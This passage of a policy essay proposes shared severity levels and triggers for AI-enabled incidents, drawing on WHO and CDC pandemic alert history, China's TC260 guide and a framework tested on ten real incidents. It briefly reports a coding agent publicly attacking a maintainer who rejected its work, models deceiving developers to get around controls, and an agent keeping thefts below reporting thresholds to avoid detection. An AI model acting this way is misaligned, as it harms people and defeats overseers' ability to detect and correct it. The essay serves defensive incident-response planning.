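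The epidemic kept growing despite the quick declaration. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August. By 17 November there were 11,613, with 5,678 deaths, and WHO named insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response. When WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised Uganda's rapid control of the virus, the country had found no new cases since 16 July. The same declaration covered both countries, which suggests that local capacity mattered more than the alert level, though the comparison is imperfect because Uganda had far fewer cases to begin with.

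### One level, and then a higher one

The declaration, formally a "public health emergency of international concern", requires an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general consults the affected country and considers the committee's advice, but makes the final decision.

The director-general then issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. The Regulations define these as non-binding advice. They expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. Emergency declarations under US cyber law have a similar limit of 120 days. In May 2026 WHO advised every country outside the affected region to keep its borders open, but it had no power to stop a country from closing them.

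An outbreak either is an international emergency or has no formal status, and critics have complained for years that this leaves officials who are worried but unsure with nothing suitable to declare. Those officials may wait for more evidence because the only available step seems too drastic. Countries discussed adding an early alert below the emergency level while negotiating the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, but they left it out.

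What they added was a level above. A *pandemic emergency* is an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets all of the following conditions:

- it has spread widely across and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
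- it needs rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, the director-general could declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals run out of beds. But the declaration changes little, because almost every duty in the amended Regulations that applies in a pandemic emergency also applies in an ordinary international emergency. WHO concluded in May and again in August that the 2026 Ebola epidemic did not qualify, but it's hard to find anything the Regulations would have required governments to do differently if it had.

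The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that countries adopted in May 2025, would tie a specific action to the new level. During a pandemic emergency, drug companies that join its sharing scheme would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, and donate at least half of that. But countries adopted the agreement before settling the annex on how the scheme works, and they could not sign the agreement until they had settled it.

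The amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. The date was a year later for four countries that had rejected an earlier set of changes. *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (Aboulenein, 2025) reported that the United States sent its formal rejection on 18 July 2025, the day before the general deadline. Italy and Israel were among the other countries that rejected the amendments.

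The US decision was a reversal, since the United States and forty other countries had originally proposed revising the rules (*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, 2024). The Trump administration objected mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. Tedros replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Head US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats*). The text mostly supports him on sovereignty, since it affirms each country's right to make its own health laws and leaves WHO's recommendations non-binding. The rejection matters for AI because many of the leading frontier developers are American, and their government has opted out of the newest version of the rules.

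### 2009: a trigger that ignored severity

In 2009 WHO had a second set of levels for influenza, with six phases. The upper phases depended on where a new virus was spreading, and no phase depended on how ill it made people. Phase 4 meant that the virus was passing between people well enough to cause outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant sustained outbreaks in a second region as well.

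WHO raised its pandemic alert level quickly in response to H1N1 swine flu. It declared its first international emergency on 25 April 2009, then moved to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 on 29 April. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, it declared phase 6. Most patients recovered without treatment.

The Phase 6 declaration also activated Britain's advance contracts for pandemic vaccine with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter. Governments across Europe ended up with far more vaccine than people wanted. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million and vaccinated roughly 6 million people. Britain's contract with Baxter had a break clause, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so officials had to negotiate a way out.

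In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that scientists who helped write WHO's influenza guidance had taken money from companies that sold flu drugs. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret, which added to the suspicion. Margaret Chan, then director-general, replied that commercial interests had not influenced the decision and that the virus had clearly met the criteria for phase 6. She had told governments on 11 June 2009 that the pandemic looked moderate. In 2011 an independent review committee led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it called the phases needlessly complex and criticised WHO for lacking a consistent way to measure severity.

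The trigger failed because WHO's phases measured how far the virus had spread, while governments had signed vaccine contracts as if the phases measured severity. WHO had adequate evidence of spread, was willing to act on it, and followed its own rules. Ordering early was reasonable because vaccine takes months to make and nobody could be sure in June that the virus would stay mild, but governments should have had a way to cancel their orders. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

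### 2014: the late declaration on Ebola

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, by which time four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people.

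The evidence for declaring an emergency existed well before August. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails in which senior WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June 2014 but held back. They worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Later that year, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded that the delay was unjustifiable. It recommended an intermediate alert level so that WHO could raise the alarm without declaring a full emergency.

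Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, defended the organisation by arguing that a declaration was not a solution in itself. He said people expected it to bring money and staff, but it mainly brought travel restrictions. Some evidence supports him. Stocking's panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member countries had imposed restrictions that WHO hadn't asked for, and President Obama did not announce the main US military deployment until 16 September, more than five weeks after the declaration.

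This was mostly a failure of willingness to act, although the trigger's design made it worse. The countries with the outbreak stood to lose trade and flights if WHO declared an emergency, with no guarantee of help in return. South Africa had a similar experience in November 2021, when its scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a reporting system hurts whoever reports first, people will probably delay their reports.

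### 2020: a divided committee on COVID-19

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly over whether to declare the new coronavirus in Wuhan an emergency. There were fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China, which was already sealing off the city. Some members thought it was too early to declare one. The committee complained of the "restrictive binary nature" of the choice and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, as Stocking's panel had done five years before.

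Tedros waited until the committee met again on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China and the virus had spread between people in four of them. This time the committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It was more critical of most governments for spending February waiting to see what would happen instead of buying protective equipment and setting up testing. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the Regulations at the time.

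WHO argues that governments had time to prepare because it issued its highest alert when there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. This is a strong reply to the charge that it caused the disaster by waiting a week. The evidence in mid-January was incomplete, partly because Chinese authorities had been slow to share it, and WHO could only issue a full alert or none, so genuine uncertainty led to delay. But the most damaging failure was governments' unwillingness to act once they had the warning.

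Tedros seems to have become more willing to decide without the committee's support. In July 2022 he declared mpox an emergency although nine members opposed it and six favoured it, and in May 2026 he declared Ebola an emergency before the committee had met.

### Scoring spread and severity separately

In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced a five-category scale, modelled on the one for hurricanes, that ranked a flu pandemic by the share of patients who died. The scale was hard to use early in an outbreak, when nobody knows that share. Doctors notice the sickest patients first, so the disease tends to look deadlier than it is.

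In 2013, Carrie Reed and colleagues at CDC described a replacement in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, and CDC adopted it as the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. The framework has two scores. *Transmissibility* is how easily the virus spreads, which analysts estimate from measures such as the share of people who fall ill in households, schools and workplaces. *Clinical severity* is how sick the virus makes people, which they estimate from measures such as the ratios of deaths and hospital admissions to cases.

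One number is not enough to choose a response. A virus that infects 1 million people and kills 0.1% of them causes 1,000 deaths, as does one that infects 100,000 and kills 1%. The first might require measures to slow transmission across the whole population, while hospitals facing the second might care more about finding and isolating each patient.

CDC makes the assessment in two steps. While data are scarce, analysts rate transmissibility and clinical severity only as low to moderate or moderate to high, which places the outbreak in one of four boxes. Later they score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7 and compare the result with past pandemics. The 1918 pandemic is at the top of both scales. The 2009 pandemic scored about 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. It spread moderately well and was usually mild, a combination that WHO's phases could not show.

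The scores guide action but don't require it. CDC's 2017 guidelines recommend handwashing and staying home when ill in any flu season, and reserve measures such as temporary school closures for more severe pandemics. State and local officials still decide whether to close a school. The framework therefore fixes the measurement problem of 2009 but doesn't address the reluctance seen in 2014 and February 2020.

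### What carries over to AI incidents

The list of diseases that countries must always notify is probably the easiest part to copy. Gomez and colleagues based their framework's grounds for immediate escalation on it: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), and loss of the developer's control. The rule that any two positive answers require notification would also suit AI, because a developer could report without knowing everything about an incident. The reporting deadline should run from when the developer first has credible evidence. If it ran from the end of the assessment, a cautious legal department could delay the report by prolonging the assessment.

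An AI authority would also benefit from WHO's ability to follow up on rumours. An outside researcher may notice before the developer does that a model is helping people with dangerous biology. If the researcher reported this, the authority could require an initial reply from the developer within 24 hours, as WHO can from a government, and keep the answer confidential unless other organisations needed it to protect themselves.

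The history of declarations is a reason to include at least one modest level between a routine report and a full emergency. Two expert bodies asked WHO for an intermediate level, but countries added one at the top instead. For AI, a middle level might commit the developer and the agency to share evidence and put staff on call, without suspending the model or making a public announcement. Officials could then choose it on limited evidence without fearing that a false alarm would end their careers.

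Two separate scores could work for cyber incidents, one for how fast an attack is spreading between organisations and another for how badly it damages each. The analogy with pandemics is imperfect because epidemiologists can compare a new flu virus with a century of past outbreaks, and there is no comparable record for AI-enabled attacks. Unlike a virus, attackers can also study defenders' plans and change their methods as soon as defenders respond.

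Nobody can switch off a flu virus, so most of a pandemic response involves changing what millions of people do. By contrast, a frontier developer whose model runs on its own servers can suspend an account or the whole service within minutes, which makes decisive early action much easier for some AI incidents than it was for Ebola. This advantage disappears when attackers have their own copy of the model, or when someone has already used its advice to release a pathogen. Once a pathogen is released, the incident is an ordinary outbreak. The Regulations would cover it, since they apply to disease "irrespective of origin or source", but the affected country, not the developer, would have the duty to notify.

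Companies had little part in agreeing pandemic alert levels, so these levels offer little guidance on getting companies to agree to a ladder. Governments negotiated the Regulations, WHO wrote the influenza phases with outside experts, and CDC's scientists designed the US framework. Companies were involved mainly through supply contracts and voluntary efforts such as the 100 Days Mission. Some of them profited when WHO declared the top phase in 2009, and even the suspicion that they had influenced the decision did lasting damage. AI developers would usually have the opposite interest, since they could lose customers when a high level is declared, so an agency should expect them to argue for triggers that are hard to meet.

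## Setting severity levels and triggers

Governments and developers who want a shared ladder have to decide how many levels it has, what the levels measure and which facts trigger a move between them. The choice of triggers probably matters most. A trigger that requires confirmed harm comes too late for a contagious virus, and officials would soon ignore one that fired at every suspicious conversation.

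### How many levels

A severity level is useful only if someone does something different when an incident reaches it. The US cyber schema only partly meets this standard, because levels 3, 4 and 5 start much the same process. The power grid alerts do meet it, since each one adds an action. WHO had too few levels in 2020, when it could issue only a full alert or none.

Extra levels also require evidence that officials won't have. In the first hours of an incident, a duty officer can probably tell a nuisance from a serious attack, but not a 6 from a 7 on a ten-point scale.

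Four levels would probably be enough for AI-enabled incidents:

1. **Warning:** the developer reviews the evidence and sends a confidential warning to those who need it.
2. **Joint assessment:** the developer and an agency share evidence and put staff on call.
3. **Containment:** the developer suspends accounts or part of a service while agencies protect likely victims.
4. **Emergency:** ministers or the White House take charge.

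The cyber and biological ladders could use the same four level names with different triggers and actions. A minister who heard "level 3" would then know roughly how serious an incident was before learning what kind it was. The parties should also agree which end of the scale is worst, because level 1 is the mildest reportable incident in some countries and a national emergency in Britain.

### What the levels measure

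The actual harm from an incident can understate its danger. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. The actual harm was rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but criminals who found the same database could have caused harm rated 4 or 5. An escalation ladder should record both ratings and use the higher one to set the severity level until the vulnerability is fixed.

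Officials should also record how sure they are, separately from the severity level. A certain but moderate harm and a small chance of catastrophe might both be rated level 2, yet the first calls for repairs and the second for more evidence. The US schema combines severity and confidence by defining its levels with words such as "may" and "likely".

Some incidents do several kinds of harm at once. An attack on a hospital might delay operations, leak patient records and cost millions, with each harm moderate on its own. Gomez and colleagues found that their own severity scale could not combine such harms. It also does not account for how vulnerable the victims are, although the same outage is far more dangerous in an intensive care unit than in a clothes shop.

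### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests show that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus | Gives the earliest warning | Nobody may ever misuse the model |
| Observed event | A thief copies a model's weights | Can come before any harm | Many suspicious events are innocent |
| Confirmed harm | An AI-run attack shuts down a hospital | Causes few false alarms | May come too late |
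| Pattern of small events | Thirty banks report similar minor thefts | Catches attacks spread over many victims | Someone must be able to see all the cases |

A ladder can use different triggers at different levels. A model's capabilities could determine how closely the parties watch it, while an observed event or pattern could open a joint assessment. Confirmed harm should raise the level automatically, but the parties shouldn't wait for it before starting containment, especially for biological misuse.

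### China's emergency guide for generative AI

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted an official guide with severity levels for AI incidents on 15 September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, it covers both companies that provide generative AI services and the departments responsible for incident response. This makes it closer to a shared ladder than a company's own policy is. But it is only guidance, and the committee gave the public less than two weeks to comment on the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024).

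China's emergency-response guide for AI-service security incidents has four severity levels. The draft called them particularly significant, significant, relatively significant and general, according to MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024). MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists three factors that determine the level: the importance of the affected AI services and data, the seriousness of the business losses and the level of social harm.

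Incidents also fall into ten categories, which the committee took from GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for classifying cyber incidents:

1. malicious software
2. network attacks
3. data security
4. information content
5. equipment failures
6. improper operation
7. security weaknesses
8. abnormal behaviour
9. natural disasters and other forces beyond anyone's control
10. other incidents

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that the guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. The response itself has four phases:

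| Phase | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Write a plan for each category and level, set up a response team, train staff, run drills, secure systems and data |
| Monitoring and early warning | Decide what to monitor, analyse the data, set up automatic alerts |
| Response | Assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, contain, recover, test the service |
| Review and improvement | Evaluate what happened, run simulations, record the lessons |

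The level determines how quickly a provider reports an incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, providers report incidents at "Level 3 and above" immediately and the rest routinely. Immediate reporting probably applies to all but the mildest of the four levels, because Werner (2024), in *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, describes a critical incident in the draft as "Grade 1", though the final version may number its levels differently.

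The guide suits an incident at an AI company better than one that somebody causes with the company's model. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan a biological attack, the AI service would keep working and the provider would lose no business, so two of the three grading factors would hardly raise the severity level. The level would depend almost entirely on estimated social harm, which is the hardest of the three to judge early. None of the ten categories is about biology, so officials would have to use "information content" or "other". TC260 discusses biological weapons and loss of control in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework.

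It is also unclear how much officials use the levels. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's cyber emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data, and regulators moved to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies. It is encouraging that they acted before serious harm occurred, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention anyone assigning the episode a level.

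A second set of Chinese rules shows what numbers add. The Cyberspace Administration of China's general rules for reporting cyber incidents have applied since 1 November 2025. CBL Translations notes that their grading guide draws on the same national standard, and Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) reports that each of its four levels has numerical as well as descriptive thresholds. Network operators have four hours to report an incident at any level but the lowest. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists some of the thresholds for this duty:

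- a leak of more than 1 million people's personal data;
- direct losses above 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000;
- illegal content on a hacked official website that people share more than 1,000 times or view more than 10,000 times.

These thresholds are easy to check, but they also contain a political judgement. Ten thousand people seeing a banned message counts as much as a million people losing their data, which fits the emphasis on controlling content that Zhang and colleagues describe in Chinese AI regulation. Any government and company that set numerical thresholds for a ladder will make similar judgements about which harms matter, and they should expect to argue about them.

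### Eight criteria, tried on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on real cases, which few designers of AI incident rules seem to have done. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI law and other fields and kept eight. They dropped the attacker's intent because responders rarely know it early and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. Someone using the framework goes through the criteria in order:

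1. **AI's role:** did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope:** does existing law exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
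5. **Harm:** has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (4) or catastrophic (5)?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility:** will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". These refer to an international response, so a discarded incident might still need a national one.

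| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Pattern, then harm |
| Researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern, then harm |
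| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A wider risk without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
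| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The framework worked best when a single serious event had a clear link to AI, as in the espionage case. The ricin plot was discarded before assessors reached the rule on weapons, because they had to establish AI's role first. In a biological incident, AI's role will often be unknown for days, so assessors should check for a weapon first and accept "AI possibly involved" as enough for a joint assessment.

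The school shooting exposes a different gap. In Gomez and colleagues' view, AI didn't cause the attack, so the framework didn't apply. But OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged violent conversations, and one of the main purposes of a shared ladder is to get such evidence from a developer to the police. The ladder's first criterion should therefore cover incidents that AI didn't cause but about which a developer holds important evidence.

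The escalations for psychological harm and for the Grok images are less well supported than they appear. Both met the harm criterion after the assessors grouped individual cases, but neither matched the scale's numerical description of level 4 in any category. The assessors presumably relied on their own judgment that this much harm was severe. That judgment seems reasonable, but another team could have applied the same rules and reached a different result.

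Ten cases are also too few to show how well the framework works. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can't represent every risk and that other assessors might disagree, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. They designed the criteria, selected the incidents and judged the results themselves. The choice of cases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to adopt the framework, because nearly all of them were already notorious. Nobody tested the framework on a large number of ordinary reports, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

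### Four faults in existing rules

The trial is more useful for finding faults in existing laws. Gomez and colleagues identified four, mainly in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

**Rules generally require confirmed harm.** The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm in almost every case, but a developer may see a model give dangerous help with a pathogen and never learn what the user did next. Gomez and colleagues interpret SB 53 similarly. They read it as counting stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. The one clear exception to the harm requirement, on their reading, is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

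The criticism cites section 1107 of California's Labor Code, which is part of the law's whistleblower protections. The duty to report incidents is in the Business and Professions Code, which has its own definition. That definition appears to be at least as strict about stolen weights, so the criticism probably holds.

**Some rules judge each incident alone.** Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and a reviewer looking at one image would have missed the scale. EU financial rules require banks to add up related incidents, but SB 53 has no such provision. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a technical flaw, a model capability or a context. Gomez and Machado (2026) add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that grouping works across companies only if they share definitions and data. Even then, companies would miss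 some patterns, as with the Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered.

**Some thresholds are too hard to assess during an incident.** The EU AI Act counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, but an on-call engineer can't decide whether one has happened. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes in advance. For a cyber ladder, a substitute for "serious disruption" might be the number of hospitals that have lost access to their records.

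SB 53 sets clear thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they are so high that a breach harming 10,000 people could fall below them. This gap is narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest, because the thresholds define a catastrophic risk, and they themselves say that a theft of model weights could qualify as an incident with far less harm.

Escalation rules designed for separate events don't fit continuous harms. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. No single event starts or ends a problem like this, so if its existence triggered the ladder, the ladder would stay triggered indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues propose the method banks use for fraud, which is to measure the normal rate and escalate when it changes abnormally.

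A trigger based on departures from the normal rate would work well for attempted misuse, which is constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's filters block an average of 400 serious requests for help with pathogens each week. If the requests are independent, the weekly total will typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400. A total of 410 would be within the normal range, but 500 would be above the average by five times the usual variation, which would be a good reason for a joint assessment. Real requests aren't fully independent, because one determined person may try 50 times, so the developer would need several months of records to learn how much the total normally varies.

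Developers hold most of these records and have the least incentive to report what they find. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reporting mandatory. It is also a reason for an agency to see the normal rate before an incident, so that a developer can't redefine it afterwards.

### When weak evidence is enough

The parties still have to decide how much evidence justifies a costly action. A simple rule from decision theory helps. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C* the cost of acting needlessly and *L* the loss that acting would prevent. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the action is wasted if the threat is false. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

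*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The figures in this example are invented. Suspending part of an AI service needlessly costs $20 million, and a biological attack that the suspension would prevent costs $2 billion. Suspension is justified if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 20 / 2,020, or about 1%. The developer should therefore suspend that part of the service even if the threat is 99% likely to be false.

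Suspending the service over one flag would be a mistake, because real offenders are so rare that most alarms do not have even a 1% chance of being correct. Suppose 10 of a model's 10 million users are planning an attack. A filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 9 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged user is an offender is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%.

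Now suppose a second, independent signal is 50 times more likely for an offender than for anyone else. For example, half of the offenders might place a suspicious order with a DNA synthesis company, compared with 1% of other users. Of the flagged users, 4 or 5 offenders and about 100 innocent people would have both signals. The probability that a user with both signals is an offender rises to about 4%, which is enough to act.

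The same rule can set a threshold for each level. The costs below are again invented, and *L* stays at $2 billion.

| Level | Cost if needless | Act when *p* exceeds | One flag (0.09%) | Both signals (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $2,000 | 0.0001% | Yes | Yes |
| Joint assessment | $200,000 | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| Containment | $20 million | 1% | No | Yes |
| Emergency | $500 million | 20% | No | No |

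The best argument for having lower levels that impose little burden is that the parties would have to ignore every single flag if their only option were to suspend the service.

The rule makes several assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- **Every real offender would succeed.** Most would probably fail, because they would still need equipment, materials and skill. If only 1 in 100 would succeed, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the threshold for containment rises from 1% to 50%.
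- **The signals are independent.** Two filters reading the same conversation will often make the same mistake, so a second flag from another filter would add much less than the DNA order does.
- **Someone knows how many offenders there are.** Nobody does. If there were 100 instead of 10, one flag would imply about 0.9%, close to the threshold.
- **Acting works and waiting teaches nothing.** A suspension achieves little if the offender already has the instructions. If a few hours' delay would bring a second signal at little risk, waiting may be better than the rule implies.
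- **Money captures the harm.** The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $20 million, and many people would pay more to avoid an epidemic.

The rule also applies to one case at a time and doesn't account for staffing. In the table, a single flag justifies a joint assessment, but 10,009 assessments would cost about $2 billion and no agency could staff them. A reviewer at the developer would first have to go through the flags, at a total cost of about $20 million, and pass on only the worrying ones.

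I don't expect officials to do this arithmetic during an incident. It is useful in the negotiation beforehand, when they can ask a company that wants a 50% trigger what costs and losses would justify it.

### Numbers or judgement

Numerical thresholds are quick to apply and fairly hard to dispute. Two people with the same facts will assign the same severity level, a company can program the trigger into its monitoring, and an official who raises a false alarm can point to the rule. Judgement is more vulnerable to pressure. In 2014 WHO officials had ample evidence about Ebola but worried about angering governments, and a fixed threshold might have forced them to declare an international emergency sooner.

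The case for judgement is that nobody can foresee every incident or measure everything that matters in the first hours. In 2009 WHO correctly followed its rule for declaring a flu pandemic, but the rule left out severity, so governments bought far too much vaccine. The record of AI incidents is much shorter than that of influenza, so early thresholds are likely to contain similar mistakes. Attackers who learn the thresholds can also stay just below them. For example, an AI agent told to avoid detection could keep each theft below the amount that triggers a report.

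An escalation ladder can use numerical thresholds to set an incident's minimum severity level and let people raise it. For example, if five hospitals lose their records, the incident is at least level 3. A named duty officer at either the developer or the agency could raise the level on judgement alone, but both sides would have to agree to lower it below the minimum and record why. This makes overreaction somewhat more likely, which is acceptable at levels 1 and 2, where a mistake does little harm. Raising an incident to level 4 should probably require more than one officer's judgement.

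Some of the numerical thresholds could stay confidential so that attackers can't plan around them. The public would still need to know the kinds of trigger and who decides, to tell whether the parties were following their own rules.

### Using company capability thresholds

Many frontier developers' safety policies already include one kind of trigger, capability thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher, called this idea an "if-then commitment" in 2024. Zhang and colleagues count twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025.

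A threshold can trigger safeguards before anyone is sure that a model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and misuse because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons. This precaution makes sense because extra safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

The policies don't form a single escalation ladder, partly because they differ so much. RAND, an American research institute, found that industry frameworks lack a consistent approach to escalation. Anthropic has safety levels, Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", and OpenAI sets thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable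 risk. If two models have each crossed a threshold under different policies, an agency can't assume that they are equally dangerous.

The parties could agree on a short list of capabilities described in plain terms, such as "can guide a novice through making a known pathogen" or "can break into a well-defended network unaided". Each developer would say which of its own thresholds corresponds to each capability. Developers could keep their own policies and tests, and the agency would get a common measure.

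Crossing a capability threshold should change how the parties respond to later events, but it shouldn't count as an incident itself. A capable model may be in use for years, and treating its existence as an emergency would keep the alert level raised the whole time. If someone gets around the safeguards of a model that can't help much with pathogens, a level 1 warning may be enough. The same event in a model above the biological threshold could start at level 2, because the possible harm is much greater.

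Developers should also notify the government when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made similar commitments. Zhang and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needs more than Anthropic's second level of security. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by asking developers to estimate when they will pass their highest existing level. An agency could use this forecast to recruit biologists or warn hospitals before the model exists.

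The main weakness is that a company can rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone while competitors continued. The policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that moving away from clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Eight of the twenty companies that promised a policy at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 had not published one by December 2025.

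A shared ladder should therefore contain the agreed thresholds itself rather than refer to a company's current policy. A developer that wants to change a threshold should have to give the other parties notice and a reason. The thresholds cover only dangers that someone thought to test for, so an event involving a model that passed every test must still be able to reach any level.

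## What each party does as an AI-enabled cyberattack grows

At first, each party sees only part of an AI-enabled cyberattack. The developer sees a user asking a model to probe networks, a cloud provider sees rented servers sending odd traffic, and a hospital sees its own systems failing. Each needs to know what to do before anyone has put the evidence together.

Four levels are probably enough for most AI incidents, but cyberattacks need a fifth because "containment" can mean either suspending an attacker's account or restricting a model for all its users. Restricting the model should require stronger evidence because it can also hinder the security teams that rely on it, while suspending the account harms nobody else.

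### An illustrative five-level ladder

The ladder below is the author's synthesis. No government or company has adopted it, and the time limits are rough guesses.

| Level | Trigger | Evidence needed | First action within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | A user seems to be preparing an attack, for example by having a model probe systems the user doesn't appear to own | One alert or outside tip, and a reviewer who finds no innocent explanation | 24 hours |
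| 2. Joint assessment | The model is working against a real organisation that hasn't agreed to a test | Developer's records that identify the target | 4 hours |
| 3. Containment | An attacker gets into one organisation, or returns after a ban | Confirmation from the developer's records or the victim's | 1 hour |
| 4. Restriction | The same method works against several organisations, and suspending accounts isn't stopping it | Matching records from at least two independent parties | 2 hours |
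| 5. Emergency | Two or more infrastructure operators have lost an essential service or are about to | The operators' own reports; AI's role need only be possible | At once |

The duties grow with the level, and each party keeps its earlier duties as the incident climbs.

| Level | Developer | Cloud provider | Cyber agency | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the activity, limits the account, saves the records | Saves its own records if the developer asks | Receives a confidential warning if others may be at risk | Keeps an emergency contact up to date |
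| 2 | Suspends the account, warns the target, gives the agency the evidence | Looks for the attacker's other accounts and servers | Assigns an analyst, looks for related reports, helps reach the target | Checks its records for a break-in |
| 3 | Blocks the method, sends indicators to other developers | Shuts down the attacker's servers | Warns likely victims and helps the first one | Isolates affected systems, changes passwords, fixes the weakness |
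| 4 | Restricts the capability for everyone except verified defenders | Applies the restriction to copies of the model that it hosts | Sets one level for the whole incident, issues urgent patching advice | Patches by a deadline or disconnects the exposed system |
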